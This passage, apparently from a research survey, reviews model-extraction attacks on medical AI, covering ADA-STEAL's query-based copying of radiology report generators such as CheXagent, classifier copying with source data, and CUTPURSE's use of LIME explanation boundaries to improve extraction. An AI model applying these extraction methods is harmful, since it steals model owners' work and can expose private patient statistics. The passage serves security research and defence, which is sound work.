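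Zephyr supplies descriptions of abnormal chests, which it could only have learned from medical text in its training data. The attacker never trains the copy on these descriptions directly, but they determine which reports the attacker tries to draw from the victim. Replacing Zephyr with the more capable GPT-4 improved the results, which suggests that the quality of this medical knowledge matters. Any attacker can get this knowledge for free, so needing it is not much of an obstacle, but it means that public medical writing partly replaces private medical data.

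The version of CheXagent used as a starting point is a bigger concession to the attacker. Shen and colleagues replaced its language part with the original public model, Mistral, and left the rest unchanged, so the part that processes images had already been trained on chest X-rays, including MIMIC-CXR. An attacker who starts from this version already has a component of the victim. The copy that came within 0.3 points of the victim on IU X-ray started this way. The IDEFICS results are a better guide to what an outsider could achieve, although IDEFICS may also have been trained on some medical images from the web.

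ADA-STEAL has an obvious weakness because its queries are slightly altered photographs of ordinary objects. A model's owner could train a simple filter to reject anything that isn't a chest X-ray, but Shen and colleagues didn't test this. They argue that existing defences don't suit models that write reports, partly because a medical report has to stay truthful. A filter would leave reports on real X-rays unchanged, as long as it rarely rejected a real X-ray by mistake.

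### Agreement on individual patients

An attacker who has data from the victim's source can make very close copies of medical classifiers. Baltz and colleagues gave their attacker a fifth of each dataset. The copy and the victim had the same architecture and started from ImageNet weights, which favours the attacker. The copies agreed with the victim on about 96% of chest X-rays in a pneumonia test and on 92% to 93% of retinal scans under the better conditions. On breast ultrasound, agreement was only about 81% even though there were only two classes, so having data from the victim's source doesn't guarantee a close copy.

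They then made 5,000 slight variants of each copy, as they had for the income classifier. In the pneumonia test, no variant disagreed with the copy on more than 4.35% of the X-rays. But even with the smallest changes, about 30% of X-rays had at least one variant that gave a different diagnosis. This doesn't mean that 30% of the diagnoses are unreliable, because an X-ray was counted even if only one of the 5,000 variants differed. But as with the income classifier, the overall agreement doesn't show which patients are affected.

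### Explanations that reveal private statistics

Many medical models work on tables of measurements, and some services explain each prediction by showing which measurements influenced it. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such explanations help an attacker who starts with one to five real records per class.

LIME, a common explanation method, divides each numeric column into ranges, by default at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the data the owner gives it. If those data are patients' records, the explanations reveal summary statistics about them. Tasumi and colleagues' attacker had to look for such statistics in the medical literature.

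The boundaries helped the attacker choose realistic values for new queries and raised agreement by up to 41 points. But an attacker who calculated the percentiles from other records of the same kind did about as well. This attacker used a tenth of the dataset in the main tests, but kept most of the benefit when calculating the percentiles from only the few starting records. Magara and colleagues then built an attack that needs no explanations. Its agreement was 16.3 points higher than an earlier attack's when the owner hid the boundaries, and 7.0 points higher when the owner showed them.

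These results assume that the attacker receives soft labels, trains a copy of the same type as the victim, and has real records from the victim's source. Under those conditions, hiding the percentiles of private records does little to protect the model, because a handful of similar records gives the attacker nearly the same information.
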